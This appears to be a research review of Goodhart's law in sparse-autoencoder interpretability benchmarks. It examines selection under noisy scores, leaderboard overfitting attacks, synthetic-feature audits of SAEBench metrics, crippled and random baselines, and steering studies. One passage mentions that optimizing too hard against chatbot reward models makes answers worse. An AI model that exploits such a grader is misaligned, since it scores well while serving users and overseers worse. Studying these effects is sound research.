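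Heavy tails alone don't establish the strong claim that selection leaves the goal below average. When the error is independent of the goal, extreme selection in these results can at worst return the goal to its average, which is no worse than picking at random. (The paper uses "strong" for a negative correlation between score and goal among the top scorers, which can happen while those scorers are still above average on the goal.) The goal can end up below average only if the error depends on it. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the heavy-tailed error tends to be largest where the goal is smallest, and selection then drives the goal to its minimum.

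Choosing the top scorer can also fail when a measure is right on average. Kwa and colleagues describe a measure that is exact for very good and very bad candidates but noisy for mediocre ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go to mediocre candidates that are overrated by chance. A benchmark could have this flaw if excellent SAEs were easy to recognize and ordinary ones were hard to grade.

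Most interpretability scores can't have heavy tails in the strict sense because they are bounded, with accuracy stopping at 1 and an AxBench grade at 2. Kwa and colleagues caution that a bounded score can still behave like a heavy-tailed one over its range. To check for this, they plotted the scores of tens of thousands of token sequences from two reward models, the networks that grade a chatbot's answers during training. The tails looked mostly light. Yet earlier researchers had found that optimizing too hard against such reward models makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the errors depend on the goal, though they can't rule out heavy tails in the models used for the earlier work. This suggests looking for trade-offs before worrying about heavy tails.

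Maier and colleagues are more pessimistic. They consider the harmful case a plausible default, because the error can grow along any dimension the measure leaves out. They are writing about AI training, which involves a far more intensive search than choosing among a few hundred SAEs, but their point also applies here, because benchmark scores leave out unlabeled structure.

### Reusing the same test

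The model draws new noise for every candidate, but in a real benchmark some of the noise comes from the test texts, which stay the same from one paper to the next. If 100 probes all had a true accuracy of 90% and made independent errors on 1,000 test texts, the best would score about 92.4% on average. A researcher who then built on that probe would be relying partly on its chance fit to those texts, which is called adaptive overfitting.

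Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how bad it can get with an attack on a competition leaderboard for yes-or-no questions:

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score better than 50%.
3. Submit the majority vote of those lists.

Each list that beats 50% matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With k submissions and n hidden answers, the final score beats chance by an amount that grows like √(k/n). On new questions, the same procedure would do no better than chance.

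The Ladder limits overfitting to a leaderboard by publishing a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeating the old best. Because a failed submission reveals little, the worst-case error in the published scores grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that an attack can still cause severe overfitting under the Ladder when the test set is small.

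Ordinary researchers cause much less overfitting than attackers do. Blum and Hardt reran a real competition with 1,785 submissions and found little overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reports that a study of more than a hundred competitions found the same. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who respond only to clear improvements are in effect already following the Ladder.

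Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to compare choosing settings such as the learning rate on separate validation data with choosing them on the test set itself. Tuning on the test set raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on a standard image benchmark and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a small language one. It left the winner unchanged on all five benchmarks and swapped at most one neighboring pair in each ranking. Often the same settings scored best on both sets, so tuning on the test set gained nothing. However, the experiment covers only single searches of 30 random settings, not years of papers that build on each other's scores.

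Unlike these leaderboards, SAEBench has eight metrics and no overall score. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this weakens the Ladder's protection, because a method that fails to set a record on one weighting of the metrics may set one on another, and each record reveals something about the test data. They attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. When the attacker saw every result that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on all criteria, in 95% of trials the final entry took first place on the reused data but not on held-out data. When the attacker saw only new records in a single combined score, this happened in 49% of trials. They leave open how often the problem occurs in normal research.

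New test texts would expose this kind of error, but they would not fix a benchmark that rewards the wrong thing. If it does, more precise scoring selects more strongly for the wrong thing. Removing all the noise from the model raises the winner's expected H from 0.65 to 0.72 when E and H are uncorrelated, but lowers it from −0.49 to −0.56 when their correlation is −0.5.

### What to measure

The sign of cov(H, S) distinguishes the weak case from the strong one. Researchers can estimate it without measuring E. They need benchmark scores (S) for a group of methods and a separate measure of how well each method reveals structure (H), for example on synthetic data with ground-truth features or on model organisms with a known hidden rule. Random error in the measure of H would make the relationship harder to detect but wouldn't reverse it. A bias shared by both measures, such as one from using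 the same LLM judge, could make a harmful benchmark look fine.

The group has to include methods that were not selected. If E and H are uncorrelated among all candidates, their correlation among the top-scoring 10% is about −0.31, because a method with a low E usually needs a high H to get into that group, and vice versa. Someone who surveyed only published methods would see a trade-off that selection created. The correlation between H and S falls from 0.26 among all candidates to 0.11 in the top group, which makes it easy to miss.

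The correlations are small even with a complete group of methods. Reliably distinguishing a correlation of 0.26 from zero takes about 115 independent methods, and the harmful case, at −0.20, takes about 200. SAEBench has that many SAEs, but many are near copies of one another. Comparing a single winner with a single earlier method gives very little evidence about the correlation.

Rescoring a method with new random seeds and new texts of the same kind shows how much of its lead is noise or overfitting. Chanin has done part of this for the SAE metrics. To find out whether the correlation between S and H has changed as the field matured, researchers would have to make many small changes to today's best method and record how each one affects both, including the changes they would normally discard.

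## Whether high scores mean that real features were found

Researchers can check whether a benchmark favors SAEs that reveal structure by generating artificial activations from features they chose, so they know exactly what an SAE should find. They can also run the benchmark on SAEs they have deliberately impaired, which should score badly.

### Artificial activations with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) defines 16,384 features, each a random direction in a 768-dimensional space. It generates each activation by selecting which features are present, multiplying each one's direction by a strength (usually around 4 or 5) and adding the results. An activation contains 34 features on average. The most common features appear in up to 40% of activations and the rarest in 0.05%. About two thirds of the features belong to trees in which a feature can appear only if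 its parent does, just as a text about golden retrievers is always about dogs.

The researchers train SAEs with 4,096 latents on these activations. That is too few to cover all the features, which is deliberate, because SAEs for real models are probably too small as well. They then compare each SAE with the truth in two ways:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures directions. It pairs latents with features one to one, in the way that gives the best overall match, and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles.)
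- F1 measures timing. If a latent is active on 100 activations and its feature is present in 90 of them, its precision is 0.90. If the feature is present in 120 activations in all, the latent's recall is 90/120 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.82.

Of the five designs tested, Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but reconstructed activations poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before picking the next, had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations even better and recovered the features even less well. They apparently used accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error. A researcher who chose among these designs by reconstruction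 would have picked one that was bad at finding features.

The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the true labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Probes also beat SAEs on real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is how people design and train SAEs, not the linear representation hypothesis. Their experiment only partly supports this conclusion. It shows that SAEs fall short even when every feature is a linear direction, so their failures on real models don't necessarily mean that the hypothesis is wrong. But it can't show that real activations are linear, because its data was linear by construction. SAEs may fail on real models both because of how they are designed and trained and because some features aren't linear. The researchers also had to guess how many features a model has and how strongly they overlap.

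Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a harsher test. They put 3,200 features into only 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time, and gave the SAEs the right number of latents and the right L0. When all the features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

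When some features were far more common than others, as in real data, TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7 to 9%, and almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so their reconstruction scores did not reflect the difference.

SAEs probably do better on real models than the low figures suggest. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, a feature's overlap with its nearest neighbor grows roughly as √(ln N / D) for N features in D dimensions. By that formula, features in the harsher test overlap about two and a half times as much as those in SynthSAEBench, which already have as much overlap as a billion features would cause in a model about the size of Gemma-2-2B.

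Knowing the true features in the data has also not been enough to settle which design finds them best. Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four designs on SynthSAEBench data. At an L0 of 20, TopK had the highest recovery score, 0.64, and Matryoshka had the lowest, 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not test plain TopK, had found Matryoshka best. The two teams measured recovery differently and used different training settings, which may explain the disagreement.

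### Which benchmark scores track recovery

Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, used SynthSAEBench to audit several SAEBench metrics. The audit covers five SAE designs, each trained at seven L0 levels, for a total of 35 SAEs. For comparison, it includes an oracle, an artificial SAE whose latents are exactly the 4,096 most common features.

Chanin built artificial versions of the benchmark's tasks. A sparse probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is present. Other tasks combine features, such as "12 and 123, or 1,037", because a human concept may not correspond to a single feature of the model. The letter L, for example, might be two features, one for the capital and one for the lowercase. As a control, some tasks use features that the SAEs are too small to have learned because they are not among the 4,096 most common. Scores on those tasks should not depend on how good an SAE is.

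The table shows the rank correlation between each score and MCC. A value of 1 means the score ranks the SAEs in the same order as MCC, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Score and setting | Features the SAE could learn | Features outside the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Sparse probing, 4 latents | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | 0.49 | 0.19 |
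| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 | – |
| SCR, 100 latents removed | −0.15 | – |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | – |

With 35 independent SAEs, a correlation smaller than about 0.33 could easily arise by chance. These SAEs come in families of seven, so they aren't independent, and the real threshold is higher.

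Sparse probing scores correlated well with MCC, at between 0.48 and 0.87 when tasks combined features in the dictionary, and between 0.55 and 0.82 when tasks mixed features from inside and outside it. In this setting, the SAE with the higher probing score tends to be the one that found more of the real directions. This is evidence against the strong claim that selecting by score makes knowledge of structure worse, but only for sparse probing, the metric that seemed most vulnerable to this problem.

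However, with 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the score can't separate good SAEs from very good ones. Its correlation with F1 was weaker, ranging from −0.22 to 0.52, though Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either MCC or F1. The artificial labels also come from the true features, whereas people label real texts with their own concepts. If those concepts differ from the model's, as with "schmarmful intent", a probing score may be less informative about structure than it is here.

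TPP should score an SAE higher when each concept has its own latents. But it had no relationship with MCC at the standard setting of 10 latents, and its correlation with F1 was −0.69. It correlated better with MCC on features the SAEs could not have learned than on those they could. Chanin suspects that TPP reflects how an SAE mixes features rather than how well it separates them.

SCR measures how well removing a few latents rids a probe of a misleading cue such as gender. It did better with 10 latents removed, but it ranked the oracle, a perfect SAE, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 50 or more latents removed, worse SAEs tended to score higher, which is the harmful case in the selection model.

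A likely reason is that a good SAE keeps a feature such as gender in one or two latents. Removing ten latents therefore also removes at least eight that carry something else, and removing 500 does much more damage. A poor SAE that spreads gender over hundreds of latents might benefit from losing that many. This would explain both failures, but the audit did not test it.

Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across variants of the artificial data. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, too few to measure a correlation with any precision, so the oracle result is the stronger argument against SCR.

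### Noise among similar SAEs

A score can track quality on average and still be too noisy to separate two similar SAEs. Chanin evaluated one SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times, changing only the random seed. When two SAEs are each evaluated once, a gap between their scores is unlikely to be due to chance if it is at least 3.93 times the standard deviation of those five scores.

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable gap |
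|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing on 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.039 |

For TPP, the gap has to be larger than the average score. The 113 datasets come from the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and SAEBench added them after its publication. Chanin found sparse probing on these datasets to be the most reliable metric in the audit. RAVEL's steadiness is less reassuring, because its cause and isolation scores each varied by about 0.02 but moved in opposite directions, so their average hardly changed.

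Training adds more noise, because the same training setup produces a different SAE from each random start. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants three times each. The variants differed only in how many inner dictionaries each training step used, from one to four. On nine of 34 scores, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs. These included SCR and TPP at their standard settings and sparse probing with one latent on the original five datasets.

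If every score had picked its winners at random, about 13 of the 34 would have done the same, so Chanin treats the count as an illustration rather than as proof. A breakdown of the variance is more informative. For sparse probing with one latent, the choice of variant accounted for only 5% of the variation in scores, while the random start accounted for 71% and changes between checkpoints for the rest. Only seven of the 34 scores showed a clear difference between variants: four basic measures, mostly of reconstruction, along with RAVEL and two settings of the 113-dataset probing.

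A share of 5% means that a single score has a correlation of about √0.05, or 0.22, with the variant's long-run average. If scores had no noise, a researcher who picked the highest-scoring of four variants would expect to get one about 1.03 standard deviations above average. With this much noise, the choice is mostly luck, and the expected advantage falls to 0.22 × 1.03, or about 0.23, standard deviations.

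This kind of luck is an example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and it doesn't favor tools that repeat visible behavior. It matters less when the candidates are very different. Chanin found that different metrics' rankings of two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for four similar Matryoshka variants.

Reconstruction error was by far the least noisy score, and the variant with one inner dictionary per step had the lowest error in all three runs. But on artificial data, the designs that reconstructed best did not find the most features. So although reconstruction error separates close variants better than the other scores do, it can consistently rank the wrong one first.

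The audit also tracked four SAEs as they trained on 1.5 billion tokens. TPP scores with 50 or more latents removed fell for all four during training, and SCR scores with 10 latents fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin treats such a decline as a clear sign of a bad metric, since a trained SAE should be better than a barely trained one.

SCR may also have declined because the BatchTopK SAEs really became worse at keeping gender in a few latents. Training improves reconstruction at a given L0, which can damage the dictionary through feature absorption. If absorption grew during training, it could have caused the decline. Matryoshka training discourages absorption, and SCR with 10 latents did not fall in the Matryoshka SAEs, which would fit this explanation. The decline alone doesn't show whether the metric is bad or the SAEs got worse.

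### What remains of the Matryoshka result

In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs led on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP, so two of the five wins count for much less.

RAVEL did well in Chanin's audit, with low noise and scores that rose during training. But it can't be tested on artificial activations because it needs a language model that answers questions. Sparse probing also did well as a measure of feature recovery. However, in the setting SAEBench emphasizes, which uses one latent and the original datasets, score differences below 0.035 mean little, and Matryoshka SAEs were only "near best." Chanin did not audit absorption because it diagnoses one fault rather than measuring overall quality.

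The SCR win still has some value as evidence. With 20 latents removed, as is usual in SAEBench, the smallest reliable gap for a typical SAE is about 12% of the score, so noise in the evaluation is unlikely to explain a lead of 30 to 40%. SCR also still correlated positively with MCC at that setting.

The best support comes from outside SAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered the most true features, and this held in most of their variations on the data. However, two thirds of the features in their data are arranged in trees, which the nested loss should handle well. Korznikov and colleagues generated data in which features occur independently, and Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly on it as BatchTopK SAEs.

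Matryoshka SAEs are probably better at finding features that form hierarchies, as many concepts in language do. If so, researchers who chose them for their benchmark scores also got a design that reveals more structure, the opposite of what the strong claim predicts.

### SAEs with parts frozen at random values

Korznikov and colleagues also looked for structure in a real model, Gemma-2-2B. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 latents and three crippled versions on the same 500 million tokens:

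- With a frozen decoder, the latents keep random directions, and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random start.
- With a frozen encoder, each latent responds to a random pattern, and only its threshold and direction learn.

The crippled SAEs nearly matched the trained ones. In the headline comparison, they scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, which is the RAVEL score. But no single crippled SAE achieved all three. These are the full results for BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 160, averaged over three runs:

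| | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The probing match comes from the frozen decoder, and the RAVEL match comes from the soft-frozen decoder. Comparing a trained SAE with the best of several noisy baselines on each metric also favors the baselines, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

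All the crippled SAEs still learned something, and the metrics depend on different parts of an SAE. Sparse probing and automated interpretability depend only on when latents are active, as Chanin's shuffled SAE showed. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn good rules for when to activate latents, so the high probing score is not surprising. When the encoder was random instead, the probing score fell to 0.638, and only about 30% of the latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. RAVEL also depends on the latents' directions. When these were random and fixed, the RAVEL score fell to 0.554, not far above the 0.5 that an edit with no effect would ideally get.

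The soft-frozen decoder is the hardest to explain away, since it equaled the trained SAE on RAVEL. But a minimum similarity of 0.8 leaves a lot of room. A direction at that limit can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

where r is the random start and f is any direction at right angles to it. If f is the model's direction for French, the latent has a similarity of 0.6 to French. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Each latent can therefore point a long way toward a real feature, while the encoder learns when that feature is present.

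Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given feature lying within reach of a soft-frozen latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This counts only latents that could match the feature exactly, but a partial match may be enough for an edit. Their follow-up fits this explanation. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which cuts the part of each direction that training can change from 0.6 to 0.31, the RAVEL score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. The score was 0.56 when the same kind of random directions were completely fixed.

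Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the crippled ones in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. The experiment didn't detect a difference in the remaining comparisons, but with three runs each, it could have missed one. On two of the three layers, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on RAVEL, so the crippled SAEs could match them while barely succeeding at the task.

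Chanin tested a more extreme baseline, an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with random encoder and decoder weights and the same L0 as a trained one. It scored clearly lower on all six benchmarks in the audit. The RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.291, and the score for sparse probing with five latents fell from 0.858 to 0.744. The automated interpretability score fell from 0.790 to 0.694, about what a judge gets by always answering that no text activates the latent. So the metrics do respond to learning, but a random SAE still scores high on some of them.

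The random encoder's score is the most important part of the argument by Korznikov and colleagues. In probing, guessing scores 0.5, a random encoder 0.638 and a trained SAE 0.721. More than 60% of the trained SAE's margin over guessing therefore needed no learned encoder weights. The test picks the best latent for each label. Some of the 73,728 latents will fit almost any label fairly well by accident, and a bigger dictionary makes such fits more likely.

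The gap between an SAE's score and the scores of its deliberately weakened copies is more useful than the SAE's score alone. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new design report this gap for each metric. They present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs.

Crippled TopK SAEs also scored close to trained ones on Gemma, and the researchers infer that TopK's success on artificial data doesn't carry over to real models. That goes too far, because if we can't tell from these metrics whether an SAE found real features, we can't use them to show that TopK SAEs failed to find any.

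### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, both as trained and with random weights. They computed automated interpretability scores for 100 latents in each SAE.

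In many settings, latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave each token a new random starting vector every time it appeared.

Latents from the control may score well because even a network with random weights passes along which word it received. Several of the latents that Heap and colleagues show from random networks respond to a single word, such as "tasks", "papers" or "small", so a description that names the word can be completely accurate.

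Heap and colleagues note that in such cases the SAE could be faithfully describing the little that a random network does. But all researchers can learn from a latent for the word "tasks" is that the text contains that word, which they can see by reading it. Automated interpretability can still score that latent as highly as one for something the model had to learn to compute. This result comes closest in this section to the original worry, because a high score can come entirely from information that is redundant with behavior. It makes the weak claim plausible for this metric, since the score depends little on structure, but it doesn't show that selecting methods by the metric would make knowledge of structure worse.

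Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each SAE latent's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is low for a latent that responds to one word and high for one that responds to many. It rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things, but generally stayed lower in random networks. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs miss what training adds to a model.

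Entropy could not replace the interpretability score, because it was also high in the control, where the latents had no clear meaning. Unlike the control, the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had some latents with both high entropy and accurate descriptions. A benchmark that counted only these latents would no longer reward an SAE for detecting single words.

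## What happened when methods were tuned to a score

The audits of SAEBench mostly compared finished SAEs. A more direct test of Goodhart's law is to raise one score and see how another quality changes. Some researchers have done this with SAE latents, keeping those that steer best and checking whether interpretability suffers. Others have optimized much harder, by letting AI agents search for high scores or by attacking a benchmark.

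### Choosing latents by what they do to the output

AxBench chose the latent for each concept by a description of the texts that activate it. Arad and colleagues, who reported a nearly threefold improvement in SAE steering, chose latents by their effect on the output instead. They multiply a latent's direction by the matrix that turns the model's last activation into scores for the next token, and list the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. They then compute two numbers:

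- The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear on the list.
- The output score is roughly the rise in the probability of the likeliest token on the list when the researchers amplify the latent. They measure it while the model reads a neutral opening, "In my experience,".

Few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. In early layers, many have high input scores but almost no effect on the output, and in late layers the reverse is true. One latent that is active on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82, but strong steering with it only makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word were "primary". Another latent has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it makes the model write fluently about hair.

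For the AxBench comparison, Arad and colleagues removed every concept whose latent had an output score below 0.1. These are the steering scores on Gemma-2-9B:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The threefold improvement is measured from the first row to the last. But the rerun without a filter already doubled the average, from 0.17 to 0.34, and the filter raised it by about half, to 0.51.

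Arad and colleagues suggest that the rerun scored higher because they sampled different instructions or because LLM judges are unstable. A difference in how the scores were averaged probably contributed too. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three grades for each response, then averages over responses. Arad and colleagues average each grade over the responses first, then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one response in five gets 2 for everything, and the other four get 2 for fluency and relevance but 0 for the concept because they never mention it. AxBench's method gives 2/5 = 0.4, while the other gives 3 / (1/0.4 + 1/2 + 1/2), or 0.86. Averaging first can never lower the score, so Arad and colleagues' figures are not comparable with AxBench's figures for other methods.

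The filter also drops concepts rather than finding better latents for them, whereas AxBench scored the other methods on every concept. The benefit may not be general. *From Input to Output* (2026) tested the same filter on 500 concept-latent pairs from Gemma-2-2B. Its figures imply that, averaged over every degree of strictness, the filter did about 6% worse than no filter.

### Interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs

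Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the two qualities most directly, in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs and six levels of L0 on each of three models: Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B. For each SAE, they measured SAEBench's automated interpretability score, steered the model with 100 random latents, and graded the results as AxBench does.

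Kendall's rank correlation between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. The correlation is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time. It was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50, and slightly negative at an L0 of 520 or more, though that negative correlation was too weak to rule out chance.

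Some of this agreement would arise even if interpretability did not improve steering. One judge uses the latent's description to predict when the latent is active, and another uses the same description to decide whether the steered text contains the right concept, so a wrong description lowers both scores.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the latents that steer best. Their selection rule works as follows:

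1. The model reads "From my experience," and the researchers record the probability p of the likeliest next token.
2. They run the model again with one latent amplified by a factor of 10 and the SAE's other latents at zero, and record the probability q of whatever token is now likeliest.
3. The latent's score is log(p/q), the change in what they call token confidence.
4. They rank the latents by this score and form sets from both ends of the ranking, taking either the top one to five latents or the top 1, 5, 10 or 20%.
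5. They measure the steering score of each set and keep the best set for each SAE.

If p is 0.5 and amplifying the latent lowers the probability of the most likely token to 0.1, the latent scores log 5, or 1.61. If that probability rises to 0.9 instead, the score is −0.59. Both are large changes, so both latents are candidates. The score doesn't depend on which words become more likely, so a latent that merely scrambles the output can rank high, and the last step has to filter it out.

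| Steering score | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the table shows gains of 41%, 37% and 13%, which average about 30%. The larger number seems to be the average difference between the two rules' percentage improvements over the unselected score. For Gemma-2-2B, those improvements are 147% and 75%, a difference of about 71 percentage points.

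Part of the remaining gain is probably luck, because the last step selects by the same score that the table reports, and a set can be a single latent, whose steering score is based on only five responses. Wang and colleagues used sets of the same size for the older rule, which selects by output score. That makes the comparison fairer, but they may not have allowed the same choice among sets under that rule.

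### Why the correlation disappeared

After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to −0.069, with an interval of −0.20 to 0.07. Wang and colleagues conclude that for the latents that steer best, interpretability is "at best irrelevant and potentially detrimental". If interpretability hindered steering, that would be the kind of trade-off the strong claim needs.

However, the figure of −0.069 compares interpretability with the percentage by which selection improved each SAE, not with how well the SAE steered afterwards. Suppose selection raises a very interpretable SAE from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less interpretable one from 0.10 to 0.30. The first still steers better, but its gain is 100% and the other's is 200%. The relationship between the three quantities is

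log(score after) = log(score before) + log(1 + gain)

Before selection, more interpretable SAEs tended to steer better. If interpretability is uncorrelated with the gain from selection, its covariance with the steering score is the same before and after selection, on this logarithmic scale. A correlation near zero with the gain therefore suggests, if anything, that more interpretable SAEs still tended to steer better after selection.

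In the 2026 conference version, Wang and colleagues describe the second comparison as using the steering score after selection, and they again report a correlation of about zero. Using this score removes the problem with percentages, but a correlation can also vanish because selection narrows the range of values being compared. For example, height predicts skill much less well among basketball professionals than in the whole population.

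The narrowing here happens within each SAE, not across SAEs as in the usual form of this explanation. All 90 SAEs are in both comparisons with the same interpretability scores, so the range of interpretability doesn't change. Suppose 60 of the 100 latents in one SAE steer with a score of 0.3 and the rest do nothing, while in another SAE only 30 do. Their averages are 0.18 and 0.09. Once researchers keep only the latents that work, both SAEs score 0.3. If the first SAE was also the more interpretable one, the correlation disappears even though there is no trade-off between interpretability and steering.

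After selection, the steering score covers only a handful of latents, while the interpretability score still covers 100 random ones. The selected latents might be much easier or harder to interpret than the average for their SAE. Using so few latents also makes the steering score noisier. Random error in an average over five latents is about 4.5 times as large as in an average over 100, and this noise pulls any correlation toward zero.

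A clearly negative correlation between interpretability and the steering score after selection would be better evidence of a trade-off, because none of these effects would produce one. In the 2025 analysis, one summary has an interval entirely below zero, from −0.14 to −0.05. However, it averages only three values, one for each language model, and none of them differs clearly from zero on its own. It, too, concerns percentage gains.

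The study therefore shows that a good average interpretability score doesn't help much in picking an SAE for steering, but it doesn't show that interpretability and steering performance conflict. A better test for a conflict would compare individual latents within one SAE to see whether those with the most accurate descriptions steer worse. Much of the data for this test already exists, because Wang and colleagues scored 1,000 latents in each SAE for interpretability.

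Even a real conflict would be between two proxy metrics. The automated interpretability score does not depend on the directions of the latents, as Chanin showed with a shuffled SAE, and latents from random networks can score well on it. So a drop in this score would not necessarily mean that researchers know less about how the model works.

### Latents matched to people's tags

Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether SAE latents chosen only for detecting a topic steer badly, as they should if good detection and good steering conflict. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange sites, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured the share of a post's tokens on which each latent was active, and looked for latents active on a large share of the tokens in posts with a given tag and on few tokens elsewhere.

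To score a match, they set a threshold for that share and count a post as a detection if the latent exceeds it. The score is a variant of F1:

2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The weight w increases the penalty for false alarms and is about 10 for a tag on 1% of the posts. If a latent detects 60 of 100 baseball posts and raises five false alarms, its ordinary F1 is 0.73 and its weighted score is 0.57. The weighting favors latents that respond only where the tag is the main subject of the post.

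Jørgensen and Hansen dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed latents with a very low output score, and kept the 50 best matches per site. On Gemma-2-9B, the chosen latents for several sites steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored around 0.6, but prompting was still better. They had tuned their method only on seven of the sites and at layer 32. Results were similar on the other four sites and at layer 17, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the performance.

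The most informative result was that steering got only modestly worse without the filter on the output score. That filter was the only part of the procedure that measured a latent's effect on the output, so people's tags on the input were enough to find latents that control the output.

Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength for each latent, which could have made the latents look better than they are. AxBench also chose a strength for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen present their tuning as a departure from it. AxBench used five instructions to choose the strength, and they used 15. When they steered with 100 random latents and kept the latents' original Neuronpedia descriptions, the scores largely matched AxBench's low ones, so better tuning of the strength can't account for most of the improvement.

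The other is that "baseball" is an easier target than a typical Neuronpedia description. Prompting also improved when the concepts came from tags, which suggests that simpler labels helped all the methods. But when the researchers restored the chosen latents' Neuronpedia descriptions, the latents still steered better than random ones with descriptions from the same source. So the matching procedure found better latents as well as better names for them.

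It is less clear how far the finding extends. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the same method. From dictionaries of 131,000 latents, they also kept only those that best matched popular topics, so the result gives little evidence about the rest.

The LLM judge may have lowered the scores. When researchers steered toward the tag "spain", the model once wrote a code comment in Spanish, and the judge gave it 0 for including the concept. Such errors hurt a steering vector more than a prompt if the vector evokes a topic without naming it. However, a small trial with Danish students found no clear bias.

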